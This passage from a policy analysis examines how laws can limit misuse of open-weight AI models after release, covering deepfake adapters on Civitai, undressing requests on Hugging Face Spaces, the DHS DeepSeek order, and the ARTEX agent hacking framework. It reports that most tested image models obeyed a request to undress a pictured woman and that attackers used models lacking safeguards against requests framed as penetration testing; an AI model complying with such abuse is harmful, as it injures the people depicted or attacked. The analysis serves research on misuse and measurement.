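After a developer releases a model's weights, a law can still bind the people who distribute copies, run the model for customers, use it at work or commit crimes with it, though it can no longer change the decision to release.

| Where a law can act | Whom it binds | What it changes | Who can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites that distribute weights | The site's operator | How easily people can find and download a copy | Anyone who has a copy or knows another source |
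| Services that run models | Cloud companies and makers of apps | Whether the service produces the harmful output | Anyone who can run the model themselves |
| Organisations that use models | Agencies, companies and their suppliers | Which models they may buy or install | Everyone outside those organisations |
| People who commit the harm | The offender | The risk of punishment | People whom the police can't identify or reach |

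### Sites that share models of real people

The best-documented case is image generators adapted to depict real people. People usually do this by training an adapter, a small file of extra weights that works only with a compatible base model, such as Stable Diffusion or Flux. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that this can take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a good home computer.

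Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models on the image-model site Civitai that their creators had tagged "Celebrity". People had downloaded these models 14,908,183 times since November 2022, an average of about 430 times each. The researchers also examined smaller samples from Civitai and Hugging Face by hand and identified 2,083 models of particular people, 96% of them women. Not all the subjects were famous, and one person whose model was tagged "Celebrity" had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

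Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, used Civitai's own "person of interest" label and found 33,804 adapters in January 2025, nearly the same total as the first count. Because two different methods gave similar totals, the number of these models on the site is fairly certain. The amount of abuse is still uncertain. Only 14.5% of the models in the first count were tagged "sexy", but Civitai's rules against suggestive images of real people gave creators a reason to hide what a model was for. Download counts don't measure abuse either, because one download might lead to no abusive images or to thousands.

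Civitai restricted these models in stages, under pressure from its payment processors. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that it first stopped creators from earning money on content showing real people and made that content harder to find. In May 2025 it banned models of real people, citing new legislation as well as the payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Tensor.Art, a similar site, "temporarily" restricted celebrity and pornographic models that July under the same pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

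No government appears to have ordered these removals, so they are better evidence of what hosts can do than of what a law would achieve. Payment companies had power over both sites because the sites needed revenue, and would have less power over a forum run by unpaid volunteers.

404 Media found that users had reuploaded to Hugging Face over 5,000 of the at least 50,000 models that Civitai deleted. The reporter could identify them because Wagner and Cetinic had kept a list of the deleted files and their hashes. Uploaders had given the models names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. People who knew about the archive could look up a model on a separate website, which linked to the copy.

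The ban therefore made these models harder to find, at least for people who weren't already in the community that shared them. Some of the missing nine-tenths were probably on private disks or on sites that the reporter didn't search, and the archivists were still uploading. The people who trade in such images also differ in skill. Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices on Underground Internet Forum Synthetic Non-Consensual Intimate Image*, find that technically sophisticated users gather in particular communities, such as those on 4chan. Beginners benefit if these users share their work.

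An earlier ban had also moved a community. In February 2018 Reddit closed a forum for sexual face-swaps that had more than 90,000 subscribers. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that many members went to MrDeepFakes, a site that combined a forum for makers with a gallery of their work. No published study appears to have counted abusive images or victims before and after either ban, so their effect on harm is unknown.

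Hosts can probably do more when they look for forbidden models instead of waiting for complaints. Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for images of child sexual abuse, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models on Civitai or Hugging Face designed to produce photorealistic images of minors. They take this as a sign that active enforcement can work. Hugging Face's rules on adults were less clear. Hawkins and colleagues read its policy as forbidding content published without the consent of the people it represents, while 404 Media found nothing in it that explicitly forbade models of real people.

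Controls on hosts have more effect on new models than on old ones. Uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped in August 2024, when Flux came out, and reached nearly 2,400 in December. Adapters for Stable Diffusion don't work with Flux, so anyone who wanted Flux's better images needed a new one. A host can't recover the old files, but by refusing such uploads it can make each new generation of adapters harder to obtain, although determined users can still train their own.

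### Services that run models for other people

Most people who want to misuse an image model would rather not install one, and they can instead use an app or website that runs the model for them. The service's operator can check requests and results, as the developer of a closed model can.

Hugging Face is such an operator as well as a distributor. Its users write "Spaces", small demonstrations that run on its infrastructure and open in a browser. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), an audit for the research group AI Forensics, collected up to 100 of the most popular Spaces for each of 14 kinds of task and used a language model to inspect the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% checked the output, and none checked the request. The audit also tested nine models that powered prominent image-editing Spaces. Each was given a picture of an AI-generated person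 and a plain instruction to make her topless, and seven did so.

The audit's last experiment measured how often people attempt a particular misuse, which capability tests leave out. The auditors put up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 distinct requests, of which 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% (about 650) were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in a picture the user had supplied. In 6.7% of the sexual requests (about 50), the target was a minor. Recognisable public figures accounted for only 3.6% of all requests, so the celebrity models on Civitai may be a poor guide to who the victims are.

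These figures count requests rather than people, and some users may have reworded a request and tried again after getting an error message. The auditors also could not tell how many of the people in the pictures were real. They call the share of sexual requests a lower bound because they had not advertised the Spaces for sexual use. But the share could be too high for image editing in general if people retouching ordinary photographs mostly use other services. Even so, the experiment is unusually direct evidence that people attempt this misuse through a service that a host could moderate.

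The findings reached Congress within days. In a letter dated 30 July 2026 (Joint Economic Committee, 2026), a senator asked Hugging Face how it reviewed an image-editing Space before the Space became public. Such a review would be easier to enforce than a search for disguised files, because Hugging Face can see the Space's code and switch the Space off.

App stores have a similar power over phone apps. Apple and Google have begun removing apps that openly offer to undress people. But general face-swapping apps can do the same thing, and *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) concludes that most of them lack adequate protection. Developers can therefore avoid a rule that covers only apps marketed for abuse by marketing their apps for something else.

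Controls on services can prevent more harm when a model is hard to run at home, so they are likely to prevent more for Ergo than for Stable Diffusion. A service that answers prompts can read them, but a company that only rents out machines may not know which model a customer has installed. A rule requiring the company to find out would also affect a hospital that rents a machine for privacy.

### The European ban on sexual imagery without consent

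Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems for making images of child sexual abuse or intimate images of people without their consent. Parliament approved the ban in June as part of a package of amendments to the AI Act. As Bouchaud and Semenzin describe it, the ban covers systems designed to produce this material and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against producing it. It applies to the companies that develop the systems and to users who make such images of real people.

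On paper, the requirement for safeguards closes the gap that makers of general face-swapping apps exploit. A company that sells a photo editor in the EU must take reasonable steps, such as checking requests and blocking explicit edits of uploaded photographs, even if it meant the product for holiday pictures. The AI Act's usual exemption for free and open-source systems doesn't cover prohibited practices, which carry the act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

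It is less clear what the ban requires of someone who publishes only weights. The AI Act distinguishes an AI system from a model, which its preamble treats as a component of a system. A website that alters photos to make people appear naked is plainly a system, but an adapter trained to depict one actress is a file that does nothing until somebody loads it into other software. Its creator might argue that the ban doesn't cover it, and a regulator might reply that the file has no purpose other than the banned use.

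Developers of general image models face a different difficulty, because users can remove a safeguard from downloaded weights. If a "reasonable" safeguard is one that works in the published version, an open-weight developer can comply easily but with little effect. If the safeguard must survive modification, few developers could comply using current methods. Removing sexual images from the training data is a plausible compromise, though Ding and colleagues cite research in which models could still produce images of child abuse after such filtering.

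A host's responsibility probably depends on what it does. Hugging Face would be easier to hold responsible for a Space that runs on its own machines than for a file that people download, because it has more control over the Space. Hosts outside the EU may ignore the ban unless they have business there to lose. The ban also covers people who generate images at home, but regulators are unlikely to find out unless those people share the results. The ban is too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

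### The DeepSeek order as a control on users

A government that can't withdraw a model can still forbid its own staff to use it. On 24 July 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security signed an order barring civilian federal agencies from buying DeepSeek's products. Agencies must also remove those products from their systems, along with other companies' products built with DeepSeek's technology. The public learned of the order only on 19 October, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026).

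The order's legal basis is a 2018 law on risks in the government's supply chain. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that agencies could ask for an exception within 60 days of the signing, and that the department's secretary must review the order every year. The defence department and the intelligence agencies have parallel orders. According to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026), the civilian order is broader because it includes products that others have developed from DeepSeek's.

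Contractors with the relevant clause in a civilian contract are also bound. They must make reasonable inquiries into whether they or their subcontractors have supplied DeepSeek products or used them on the contract, and they have three business days to report any they find, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). This may be difficult for a software company that bought a component without asking the supplier which model the component used.

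The main aim is to protect government data. The department's reasons include that DeepSeek sends prompts to servers in China and stores user data there, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. These are good reasons to keep officials off DeepSeek's own app, but they apply much less to a copy of the weights on an American server, which doesn't need to send anything to China. The department also warned that the models might contain malware or other vulnerabilities and could produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content. Those concerns could also apply to local copies and derivatives.

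The order may not have changed much even inside the government. In June 2025 FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened* reported that the Department of Agriculture had recorded a single attempt to reach DeepSeek since January, and that several departments had already blocked it. Those figures cover only DeepSeek's own service. Staff could also have unknowingly used other companies' products that contained a DeepSeek model, and the contractors' reports might show how common such products were.

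TechRadar's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* notes that the order doesn't stop individuals from downloading or running the models. It therefore doesn't restrain a criminal who uses DeepSeek to write phishing emails and has no federal contract. If data leaks from agencies fell after July, that would be evidence that this kind of control protects users, but it would be almost no evidence on whether restricting a model protects the public from other people's misuse.

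### Where export controls can still work

Export controls usually act on a seller. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), a Lawfare article, argues that they can still work after a release, but only "at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a step that users can't easily go around.

Khawam begins with the June order against Anthropic, for which the government needed only a letter because access ran through the company's own service. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that the letter, sent on 12 June, was never published, and that the government exempted certain trusted partners two weeks later. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American institutions.

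To control the use of an open-weight model, a government has to restrict something users need besides the weights. It could restrict the upload, but only before release. It could also restrict hardware. Controls on the sale of advanced chips, or on the rental of machines that contain them, can make the largest models harder to run even when the weights are free, but they can do little about small models. A third option is to target the business around the model. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that China is giving weights away to sell the technology and services that go with them. If so, sanctions could threaten the developer's revenue from foreign customers and discourage future releases, but the copies already abroad would keep working.

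An article in Just Security objects that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their customers are, which would destroy open access, and would do little about domestic misuse. The second objection also applies to controls on chokepoints such as chips. An export rule can keep chips from a foreign intelligence agency, but it doesn't stop an American from using a model on a laptop to defraud other Americans. Such controls work best against foreign misusers who need a lot of computing power, who are a small share of the people who misuse open models.

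### Laws against the person who does the harm

Fraud, blackmail and breaking into computers were crimes before anyone released a language model. Unlike controls on a model, the laws against them still apply if an offender switches to another model. They also don't restrict legitimate users such as hospitals and researchers. But they can be enforced only after someone has caused or attempted harm, and only if the police can find that person.

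Legislators have had to write new offences for sexual deepfakes. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalise making such material and then making it public, so a person who makes an image and keeps it would not commit that offence. The newer ban in the AI Act goes further by covering people who make the images. A US federal law requires platforms to take down reported images. Several of the 63 US state laws that Ding and colleagues reviewed punish the "creation" of an image without making clear who counts as its creator. That could be the person who typed the request, the person who trained the adapter, or conceivably the company that built the app.

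Targeting the people who supply tools to others might be more efficient. Hawkins and colleagues found that the celebrity models on Civitai came from 2,804 users, one of whom had uploaded 975. Banning or prosecuting a few prolific suppliers could slow the flow of new models a good deal. But almost half of the uploaders had shared only one model, and because making one takes minutes, others could replace those who left.

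### What happened when Britain blocked piracy sites

No published study appears to have measured how any of these controls affects harm from open-weight models. But researchers have measured the effects of similar controls on other online goods and services that people can easily copy or replace.

British courts have repeatedly ordered internet providers to block customers' access to piracy sites. The sites stay online, and customers can get around a block with a virtual private network, which disguises the connection. In *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, Danaher, Smith and Telang (2015) studied how people reacted to blocks by comparing the individual browsing records of heavy users of the blocked sites with those of people who had used them little or not at all. Other changes, such as a popular new series on a legal service, should affect both groups, so if the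 heavy users changed their habits more after the block, the block was the likely cause.

When internet providers blocked only The Pirate Bay in 2012, its users mostly moved to other piracy sites or got around the block, and they did not watch more from legal sources. After providers blocked 19 major sites at about the same time in late 2013, users of those sites increased their use of paid legal streaming by 12% on average.

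*Website Blocking Revisited* (2016), by the same researchers, studied a larger round of blocking. After providers blocked 53 sites in November 2014, visits to those sites fell by 90%, and visits to unblocked piracy sites did not rise. Total piracy fell by 22% among the people affected and by 16% among all users, while visits to paid streaming services rose by 6%. The follow-up lasted only a few months in each case, so people may have later returned to piracy. The film industry's trade association also helped to fund the research centre where the researchers worked, though their null result for The Pirate Bay did not favour the industry.

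The difference between blocking one site and blocking many is what one would expect if users switch to substitutes. They could easily find another site by searching when only one was blocked, but once dozens were blocked, some evidently decided that piracy was no longer worth the trouble.

### What happened when police closed attack services

In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, the attacker floods a website or an internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Services called booters sell these attacks for a few tens of dollars a month. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) uses five years of data on attacks, and the numbers that booters published about themselves, to test whether attacks fell below the trend predicted by a statistical model after each police action.

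Well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect on attacks. Closing an individual booter reduced attacks briefly. Broader disruption had longer-lasting effects. Attacks worldwide fell for 13 weeks after a large hacking forum shut its market for booters in 2016, and an FBI operation against 15 booter sites in December 2018 reduced them by about a third for at least ten weeks. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp et al., 2019) studied the FBI operation using traffic data from network operators. It also found only a temporary reduction, and one of the booters soon resumed business at a new address.

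Collier and colleagues found a more encouraging result from advertising. For about six months from the end of 2017, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search adverts to tell people looking for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American ones continued to rise. The comparison is imperfect because other things may have changed in either country. But the campaign was cheap, and it reached potential customers before they had bought anything.

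Later police operations were larger, but their effects did not last longer. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu and colleagues, 2025) examines an international campaign that began in December 2022 and seized booters' web addresses in two waves. Over half of the sites seized in the first wave returned, after a median of one day, and all of those seized in the second wave returned, after a median of two. The returning sites had 80–90% less traffic than before, because many customers did not follow them to their new addresses. The first wave reduced attacks worldwide by 20–40%, the second had little visible effect, and the overall reduction lasted about six weeks at most.

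These effects look smaller when spread over a year. If attacks fell by a third for ten weeks, then returned to their previous level, the FBI operation prevented about 6% of the attacks that would have happened that year. A fall of 20–40% for six weeks prevents 2–5%. Police might do better by repeating the operation if each round works as well as the last, but the second wave after 2022 suggests that later rounds may not.

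### How far the comparison extends to weights

Piracy sites, booters and model hosts are all easy to replace, and their users range from the casual to the determined. Moving any of them to a new address probably loses many of the casual users. The 80–90% fall in traffic to relocated booters makes it plausible that the disguised copies on Hugging Face reach far fewer people than the originals did on Civitai. The British results also suggest that a rule covering all the large hosts at once would achieve much more than pressure on one of them.

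The comparison fails in an important respect because a downloaded model needs no continuing service. A booter's customer depends on it for every attack, so closing the booter stops him at least until he finds another. A person who streams pirated films must return to a site for each film. Someone who downloaded an image model in 2024 can make pictures with it indefinitely without returning to any site. Civitai's ban could not affect the nearly 15 million downloads already made.

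This limit can be put in a simple formula:

*fall in misuse = q × e*

*q* is the share of misuse that depends on a service the authorities can reach, and *e* is the proportion by which the control reduces misuse through those services. For booters, *q* is close to 1, and *e* was about a third in the FBI operation. If only 30% of the misuse of some open-weight model went through hosted services, an equally successful operation would reduce total misuse by about 10%, perhaps for only a few weeks. The 30% is invented because nobody appears to have measured *q* for any open-weight model.

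The motives of users also differ. Many pirates wanted to watch a film and could do so legally for a modest price, which made piracy easier to give up. A fake nude of a classmate has no legal substitute, so a person who wants one may be more willing to look for another tool. But many such people may act on impulse and lack technical skill, in which case a small obstacle could be enough to stop them. The piracy studies can't show which of these matters more.

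Another difference is that Danaher, Smith and Telang could observe piracy itself and Collier and colleagues could count attacks, whereas the available figures for image models are uploads, downloads and requests, which all come before the harm. Downloads from a host could fall by 90% while people with old copies made as many images as before.

The comparison with booters is closest for apps and websites that run a model for their users. A service that makes fake nude images from uploaded photographs resembles a booter in nearly every relevant way, since it sells harm that its customers couldn't easily produce themselves and has to stay online to do so. Based on the evidence from booters, closing such services would probably reduce abuse for weeks rather than years unless the authorities kept closing them. The evidence gives much less reason to expect even a temporary reduction from acting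 against a model file that runs on a home computer.

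## Which records of harm are missing and how they could be collected

Hosts count downloads automatically, but nobody can count the harm from open weights without investigating individual incidents. A complete record has to establish four facts:

1. An incident happened.
2. Somebody used AI to carry it out.
3. The AI was a particular model.
4. Access to that model's weights made a difference.

The last two are hardest to establish when the offender used a private copy of the model, because the developer has no log and the only record may be on the offender's computer.

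### Why the four facts are hard to establish

Many incidents go unreported. A student may not learn that a classmate has made a fake nude of her, and a company that discovers a break-in may keep it quiet. Even when a victim reports an incident, it may not be clear whether AI was used. A fraudulent email, for example, looks much the same whether a person or a language model wrote it.

Attacks by AI agents are easier to recognise, at least for now. In July 2026 a developer published ARTEX, a free program in which AI agents carry out most of a penetration test, a staged break-in that companies commission to find their own weaknesses. Criminals and state hackers soon used it for real break-ins. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026), Microsoft found that ARTEX's rapid retries and bursts of varied requests stand out in a victim's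 logs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that such tools are generally noticeable in similar ways, but warned that future ones may be stealthier. If so, security companies could record fewer AI attacks while the real number rises.

Recognising ARTEX doesn't reveal which model is behind it, because ARTEX has no model of its own. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* explains that an operator can connect it to models from Anthropic, OpenAI or any service with a compatible interface. Investigators often learn which model an attacker used only because the attacker was careless. After data thefts from South Korean banks in autumn 2026, the American security company CrowdStrike found folders that the attacker had left open to the internet. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* reports that ARTEX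 was running mainly on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The attacker had also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, and had asked Claude for help finding potential buyers for the data.

Investigators can also identify a model when malware calls it through a hosting service. LameHug, malware that Ukrainian officials reported in July 2025, sent its requests to an open-weight Qwen model through Hugging Face, as Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE* describes. Anyone who examined the malware could see which model it called. A careful attacker with a private copy leaves neither open folders nor calls to a host, so the cases in which investigators name a model don't represent the rest well.

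Establishing whether the weights mattered is even harder. A person can use a DeepSeek model through DeepSeek's own service, through a cloud host or on a private machine. A ban on publishing weights would remove the private copies and the independent hosts, but not DeepSeek's own service. Some ARTEX users evidently don't run their own models. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that Amazon's decoy systems recorded one campaign in which attackers stole keys to AI services and used them to pay for the AI that searched for more keys.

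The model may also have contributed little to the damage. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced a campaign in which a hacker used DeepSeek to find targets and start attacks without further instructions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* lists three flaws that the AI tried and failed to exploit by itself. The hacker stole data by exploiting a different flaw manually. A database that listed this theft under DeepSeek could mislead readers about the cause, even though DeepSeek was one of the hacker's tools.

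### Fifteen records from a thousand incidents

These gaps multiply. Imagine 1,000 incidents in a year in which people misused open-weight models. Victims report 30% of them, investigators recognise the use of AI in 20% of the reports, and they identify the model in 25% of those:

*1,000 × 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 15 usable records*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 incidents occur in a year, 60 are recognised, and investigators identify the model in 25% of those, which produces 15 records. If they identify the model in 50% of recognised cases the next year, there will be 30 records, although the amount of harm is the same. The number of records can even rise when harm falls. If a rule prevents 400 of the 1,000 incidents, 6% of the remaining 600 are recognised, and the identification rate doubles to 50%, the number of records rises from 15 to 18, and the rule would appear to have failed.

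An evaluator who knew the three percentages could estimate the number of incidents by dividing the count by the product of the percentages, which is 1.5% in the first year. But one who missed the improvement in identification would divide 30 by 1.5% and conclude that there had been 2,000 incidents.

Random variation adds to the problem. If the expected count is 15 records a year, the actual count would fall between about 7 and 23 in most years. A restriction that prevented 9% of incidents, as in the earlier example, would remove one or two records, a change nobody could distinguish from chance. Also, none of the 15 records yet establishes that access to the weights made a difference.

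### Who counts each kind of harm

| Harm | Who usually counts it | What they count | What could separate open models from closed ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse and intimate imagery | Hotlines, police and online platforms | Reported images, web pages and cases | Traces in the image, files on a suspect's computer, offenders' discussions of their tools |
| Fraud | Police, banks and consumer agencies | Complaints and money lost | Rarely anything the victim can see |
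| Cyberattacks | Security companies and government agencies | Intrusions they detect or investigate | Attackers' files, transcripts and accounts |
| Biological misuse | Police, intelligence and health agencies | Very rare cases, some of them secret | A suspect's devices and accounts |

The clearest evidence about open models concerns images of child sexual abuse. Casper and colleagues rank modified open-weight models as the most common tools for making these images, relying partly on the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity whose analysts examine reported material. The ranking doesn't show how many children were harmed through each tool. Counts of images are also a crude measure, since one offender can generate thousands in a weekend. Counts of altered intimate images of adults probably miss a larger share than counts of child abuse images do, because the adults usually have to find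 the images themselves before they can report them.

In fraud cases, the bank knows how much money moved and the victim knows what the message or caller said. An agency can ask victims whether they suspected AI, but their answers are guesses, and greater public awareness of voice cloning could raise the number who say yes even if fraudsters' methods haven't changed. Even a victim who correctly identifies a cloned voice can't tell whether it was made with an open model or a paid service.

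There are more counts of cyberattacks than of fraud, but they measure different things. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) reports an 89% increase in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" during 2025. As worded, this counts attacks by groups that use AI, which may include attacks in which AI played no part. CrowdStrike later counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in October, before the month was over. ARTEX was spreading quickly and analysts were learning to recognise it, both of which would raise the count.

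TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. The attacks might have increased without AI. TeamT5 could not always identify which model the groups used, though it had obtained scripts and logs showing DeepSeek in use. It had recorded no incident involving Kimi K3, a stronger model that TeamT5's researchers thought was too expensive for hackers to run. A model's score on a hacking test can therefore be a poor guide to how often it is used in attacks.

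The FBI has come closest to comparing models across attackers. In a notice of 13 November, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, it found that Chinese models were the most common on the ARTEX installations attackers controlled, and that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. The FBI attributed this to their ability, low cost and lack of visible safeguards against requests presented as penetration testing. The notice covers only the models attackers had connected to one tool, so it doesn't show what share of all cyberattacks used open or closed models.

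Public databases of AI incidents inherit these weaknesses. *AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Surge as Adversaries Exploit and Target AI Systems* (2026) is a single entry in the OECD's incident monitor, but the CrowdStrike report it summarises covers many attacks. The entry's computer-written summary doesn't name any model. Counting such entries would measure publicity as much as harm.

For biological misuse, even an accurate count of known cases may be of little use. A year with none could mean that nobody tried, that everyone who tried failed, or that the authorities kept an attempt secret. These possibilities have very different implications for policy.

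### The attacks in 14 countries

On 29 October 2026 CrowdStrike published an unusually detailed attribution of attacks to users of a DeepSeek model. It said that a Chinese-linked espionage group, which it calls Vapor Panda, had used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and American semiconductor and defence firms. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes CrowdStrike as saying that it saw the activity "against entities in at least 14 countries over an 11-day window".

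The count of successful attacks depends on the standard of proof. CrowdStrike's report confirmed that the group had been active inside nine organisations after breaking in. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the company told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 targets had been compromised, including some cases in which it had only moderate confidence. A database could reasonably record 9, 140 or more than 200 incidents, as long as its compilers stated whether they were counting confirmed intrusions, probable ones or attempts.

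The evidence that the group used AI is strong. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts in which an operator gave the agents instructions in Chinese, and it saw more than 1,500 commands an hour, compared with up to 40 for a person. The evidence about which model the group used is nearly as strong. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that ARTEX ran mostly on DeepSeek and also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify.

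It is unclear how the group accessed DeepSeek. The planning agents in a single intrusion processed roughly 1.4 billion input tokens, so an attacker would have good reason to avoid paying a service for each one. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* says the group may have cut its costs by running models on its own systems. If it did, public weights were useful to it, although it might have managed without them.

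Factors other than the model also contributed to the break-ins. In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agents authentication keys from a 2022 export of the body's mail directory, which it had probably not changed since. The agents could use these keys to forge an administrator's credentials. Replacing the keys would have blocked that route whichever model the attackers used.

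CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, but its evidence is specific, and Microsoft and the FBI have described similar use of ARTEX. The finding shows that a capable group used a DeepSeek model to attack many organisations at once, but not how many of the intrusions would have failed if DeepSeek had kept its weights private. A Chinese espionage group could probably have paid for DeepSeek's own service or connected ARTEX to another model. TeamT5's chief analyst says that Western models' stricter safeguards take much more effort to bypass, so switching to one might have slowed the group down. But hackers had misused both ChatGPT and Claude Code in other attacks.

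Readers can easily miss these distinctions. Ding and Anderson summarise the finding in one sentence of a Bloomberg article, saying that hackers used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. The sentence is accurate, but because the article is about open-weight models, a reader could easily take it as evidence that publishing the weights caused the attacks.

### What hosts and cloud companies could report

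The cheapest improvement would be for sites that host models to publish better figures. Besides counting downloads and derivatives, Hugging Face could estimate how many different people download each model, and label derivatives whose makers advertise that they have removed the safeguards. Researchers could then see whether a rule on releases had reduced the supply of dangerous copies.

Counting people instead of downloads reduces privacy, because the host must recognise the same person across visits. Someone who downloads a model to study extremist propaganda may not want the host to keep a record of it. Publishing only monthly totals and deleting the underlying logs quickly would each reduce the risk. The totals would still leave out copies that people pass to one another.

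Cloud companies that run open-weight models for customers see misuse more directly, and could report how many accounts they closed for fraud, hacking or abusive imagery, broken down by model. Their billing records may also show which models attackers used through stolen keys, and when. Such reports would be especially useful for large models, which few people can run at home.

However, a company has to inspect prompts to find most abuse, and some of those prompts contain medical notes or legal advice. Automated checks reduce how much staff read, but the company still has to pay staff to review mistakes and appeals. Counts of closed accounts would also be hard to compare. A careful company that closes 500 accounts could look worse than a negligent one that closes five, and a single attacker with 50 stolen keys could appear as 50 customers. Each company would therefore have to state how many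 requests it checked and how it grouped accounts.

### Identifying the model behind an output

Image generators can leave statistical traces in their pictures, and developers can add watermarks as deliberate traces. An investigator could compare an abusive image with the traces of known models to help identify which one made it. Casper and colleagues list this forensic work among the main unsolved technical problems for open-weight models. Derivative models make it harder, because fine-tuning may change the traces and users can remove a watermark. A short text message may contain too little information to identify any model.

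Even an accurate test can give misleading totals. Suppose 100 of 1,000 abusive images came from model A, and a test recognises 90% of those but wrongly attributes 5% of the other 900 to A. It will attribute 135 images to A, 90 correctly and 45 wrongly. A third of the attributions are therefore wrong, which might be tolerable in a national estimate if researchers know the test's error rates, but not in a prosecution.

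The forensic laboratory would need abusive images to test, so it would have to work under the same strict controls as the police and hotlines that handle them now. It would also have to keep adding new models and their many derivatives to its collection. A watermark that identified the individual user as well as the model would give the police more information, but it would expose journalists and dissidents to anyone who could read it.

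Seized computers are a simpler source of evidence. When police already have a warrant to search a suspect's machine, they can record the hashes of any model files and compare them with published hashes. A match identifies the exact file and shows that the suspect had a private copy. Recording this in every relevant case would take little work and reveal nothing about people who aren't under investigation. However, the records would cover only offenders whom the police catch, often months after the offence, and modified files would not match.

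### Incident reports that name the model

Governments could require organisations that suffer serious incidents to say which model the attacker used. The reporting duties in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly bind developers, but cybersecurity rules apply to victims. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, many hospitals, energy companies and other important organisations must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, then send a fuller notification and, generally about a month after that, a final report. The final report covers the likely root cause, so governments could add questions about AI without creating a new reporting system.

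A useful form would let the organisation answer "unknown" when asked which model the attacker used. A hospital forced to name one might choose whichever model had been in the news. The form should also ask for the evidence behind the answer, the investigator's confidence in it, the model's exact version, and whether the attacker used a service or a private copy.

The version matters because developers sometimes reduce a model's abilities. Ding and Anderson report that Moonshot scaled down the offensive hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro and that Tencent removed some hacking functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it. If a record listed only "Kimi", researchers could not tell whether attackers had moved to the weaker version or kept using Kimi K3.

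Answering these questions can take specialists days, and a small clinic may have nobody who can do it. Detailed reports may also expose private data, unfixed weaknesses and facts that a customer could use in a lawsuit. A government could instead pay specialists to investigate a random sample of reported incidents. If they examined 200 incidents thoroughly and found that AI had been used in 60, while the routine reports had recorded its use in only 40, officials could estimate how much the routine reports miss. Repeating this each year would show whether a rising count reflected more misuse or better detection.

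Two security companies could also compare their records to estimate how many incidents neither had seen. If one records *n₁* incidents, the other *n₂*, and *m* appear in both lists, the estimated total is:

*N = (n₁ × n₂) ÷ m*

If one company lists 60 incidents, another lists 50, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 300, including incidents that neither company recorded. This calculation is valid only if being on one list doesn't change an incident's chance of being on the other. Companies with different customers will have little overlap, which makes the estimate too high. To find the overlap, the companies have to share victims' identities, at least with a trusted third party, and victims who were promised confidentiality may object.

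### Asking victims

Surveys can find incidents that victims never reported. Governments have long used them to measure ordinary crime, and a survey that asked about scams and sexual deepfakes could estimate what share of these incidents reaches the police. Evaluators could then use that estimate as the first percentage in the 15-record example instead of guessing.

Measuring rare harms requires large samples. If one adult in 200 had experienced a particular harm during the year, a random survey of 10,000 adults would find about 50 victims. Chance alone could make the count as low as about 36 or as high as about 64, so the survey could not detect a 9% fall. A survey ten times as large would be more precise but could cost millions of dollars.

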